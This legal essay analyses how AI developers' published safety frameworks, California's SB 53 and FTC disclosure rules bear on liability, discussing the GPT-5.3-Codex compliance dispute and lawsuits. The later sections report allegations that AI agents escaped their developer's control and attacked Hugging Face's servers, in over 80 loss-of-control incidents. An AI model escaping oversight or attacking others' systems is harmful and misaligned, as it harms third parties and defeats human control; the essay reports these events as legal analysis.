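Suits over ChatGPT's effects on individual users already follow this pattern. A San Francisco woman alleges that the chatbot fed the delusions of a man who stalked her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, her claims are that OpenAI was negligent, designed the product defectively, gave no adequate warning and broke California's Unfair Competition Law. Breach of contract is not among them. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a user's lawyers quote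 chief executive Sam Altman's reply to criticism from safety researchers, "we are committed to doing it", and then allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing into a week. They use the promise to show that OpenAI knew what it should have been doing.

### Should voluntary standards count against their authors?

Companies have a good objection to this use of their policies. A careful company may hold itself to a standard well above the law's. If jurors treat every departure from that standard as negligence, the company would have faced less risk of liability with a weaker policy or none. A competitor that promised nothing would have no policy for a plaintiff to quote.

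The Indiana Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002). A customer had slipped on a puddle in a store, and the jury heard about the company's internal rules on spills. The trial judge told jurors that those rules tended to show what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The supreme court held that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial, because a company's rules may demand more than ordinary care. The law measures care by what a reasonable person would do, not by what the company believes it should do.

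That limit on how jurors use a policy is sensible, but it doesn't justify hiding the policy from them. There is little industry practice in AI safety, so a developer's own analysis may be the best evidence of which dangers it could foresee and which precautions it could afford. A jury can consider that evidence while accepting that the company aimed higher than it needed to.

SB 53 also changes the incentive argument. The law requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can no longer avoid the risk by publishing nothing, but they can still reduce it by putting less in the framework. The objection therefore now applies only to what frameworks contain. The California Legislature also declared in the act that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, and it preserved duties and remedies under other laws. A developer therefore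 could not argue that complying with SB 53 automatically protects it from a negligence suit.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 but argued in August 2026 that the law should go further (Fortune, 2026).

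Such a company must do the following:

- **Write a framework.** It has to describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models used inside the company.
- **Follow it.** The law's words are "write, implement, comply with", so publication alone is not enough.
- **Publish it clearly and conspicuously** on its website. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
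- **Tell the truth about it.** The company may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it is following the framework. Smaller developers of such models are also barred from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which broadly means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

A company that breaks any of these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue to recover it. In its analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A company chooses its safeguards without state approval, but the state can penalise it for not using them.

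### Whether a disclaimer could weaken a statutory duty

A developer cannot escape this law by writing "we make no promises". The duty to comply comes from the legislature, so the state does not need to prove that anyone made an offer or relied on it. A framework that claims the right to skip any safeguard is a harder case, because a company that skipped one could say it was following the framework as written. A court would probably reject that argument, because the law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and a protocol that is optional at every step hardly fits that definition. The legislature also told courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes.

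Hedges are much more useful to a developer. The law makes a company follow its own text, but a company that writes that it "may" do something complies whether or not it does it. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut down a dangerous system, so it would not breach that sentence by leaving the system running. OpenAI's firmer rule against deploying a model that is still too risky gives the attorney general much more to enforce. SB 53 therefore rewards the vague drafting that Stelling and colleagues criticised, although a framework too vague to describe the company's approach might not satisfy the first duty.

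Reservation clauses matter less in a safety framework than in a handbook, because the law already lets companies revise their frameworks. It sets a deadline for publishing a change but does not expressly require a company to publish the change before acting on it. A developer might therefore weaken a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the revision up to 30 days later. The ban on misleading statements would limit this tactic if the company meanwhile claimed to be following the version on its website.

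The prominence test has a small role here because Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, which now contains the framework rules, requires clear and conspicuous publication of the whole document and has no separate rule for exceptions. But a company that moved an important exception to another page, with no link from the framework, would have trouble arguing that it had clearly published its framework.

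### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The argument depended on a few words in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is separate from its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

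Altman had said the model was the first to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. Under the framework, models at that level needed extra safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and internal expert judgment that the model lacked this ability, though it admitted having no definitive way to measure autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

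In a handbook case, that clarification would be a poor disclaimer. It was a sentence in one document that narrowed a promise in another, and it appeared only when the model was released, so someone who had read the framework before then would have had no notice of it. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the original wording was ambiguous.

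But OpenAI was disputing what it had promised, not trying to withdraw a clear promise, and ambiguity can help a company in that kind of dispute. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that the framework required the safeguards. If both readings were reasonable, a judge might hesitate to penalize OpenAI for following one of them. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest misreading could protect OpenAI's public statements about compliance. But that exception does not cover the duty to comply, so it would not excuse a failure to apply the safeguards.

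The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary. He describes the statute fairly, and the freedom it gives companies is why the wording of the plan matters so much.

### Disclosures that qualify a claim

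The closest equivalent to the handbook tests outside employment law is the deception test used by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decisions.

A company can sometimes prevent a claim from misleading people by adding a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure. In its 2013 guide *.com Disclosures*, the FTC advised companies to consider how close the disclosure is to the claim, how prominent it is, whether readers can avoid it, whether other parts of the page distract from it, whether it needs repeating and whether its language is plain. This standard combines the prominence and clarity tests.

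The FTC's rule is stricter than handbook law because a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot contradict it. If a disclosure shows that the headline is false, the advertiser has to change the headline, even if the disclosure is in large type. Courts in handbook cases usually let a good disclaimer cancel the whole disciplinary procedure. Under the FTC's rule, a company that advertised "we test every model before release" could not rely on a bold notice underneath saying that it might skip the tests.

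For example, a disclosure could be enough under the rule for Google DeepMind's exception for low-risk releases, because the exception narrows the company's claim about testing without reversing it. But the exception is in a footnote written in specialist language, which makes the disclosure weak.

The FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, and few people read a safety framework before choosing a chatbot. The federal ban on deceptive practices is more likely to apply when a company repeats a promise in its marketing and leaves out the qualification. Only the government can enforce that ban, so a disappointed customer would have to sue under state law.

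### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law in its caption. The caption does not list SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a claim under it can rest on breaches of other statutes.

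The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but that it removed safeguards during experiments, missed signs that agents had escaped and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27.

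Prominence and clarity could matter to the claim that OpenAI misled people. A denial of any contract would be irrelevant, since the state is not trying to enforce one. But OpenAI would have a better defense if it had told readers, in plain words beside its assurances, that it tested models without their usual safeguards and that the models might escape. A hedge such as "as appropriate" in its framework would help much less if the company had made firmer statements elsewhere. Liquid Air had the same problem in *Swanson* because of the memorandum it gave its drivers.

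Neither test has much to do with the nuisance claim. For that claim, the state has to show that OpenAI interfered with rights shared by the public, which a company can do without promising anything. An attack on someone else's servers would be no less of a nuisance if the disclaimer passed both tests.

OpenAI's reply does not depend on the wording of its promises either. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of any improper gains and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

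Four non-profit groups had filed a broader suit under the same law a few days earlier, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups cite the July attack, other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, and the companies' own warnings about the technology. They quote Anthropic's statement to investors about the scale of harm a catastrophic AI incident could cause, and argue that the companies "have no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups suing over a general danger. If they can show this, a disclaimer would help the companies little, because the groups are relying on those incidents and the companies' admissions about the risks.
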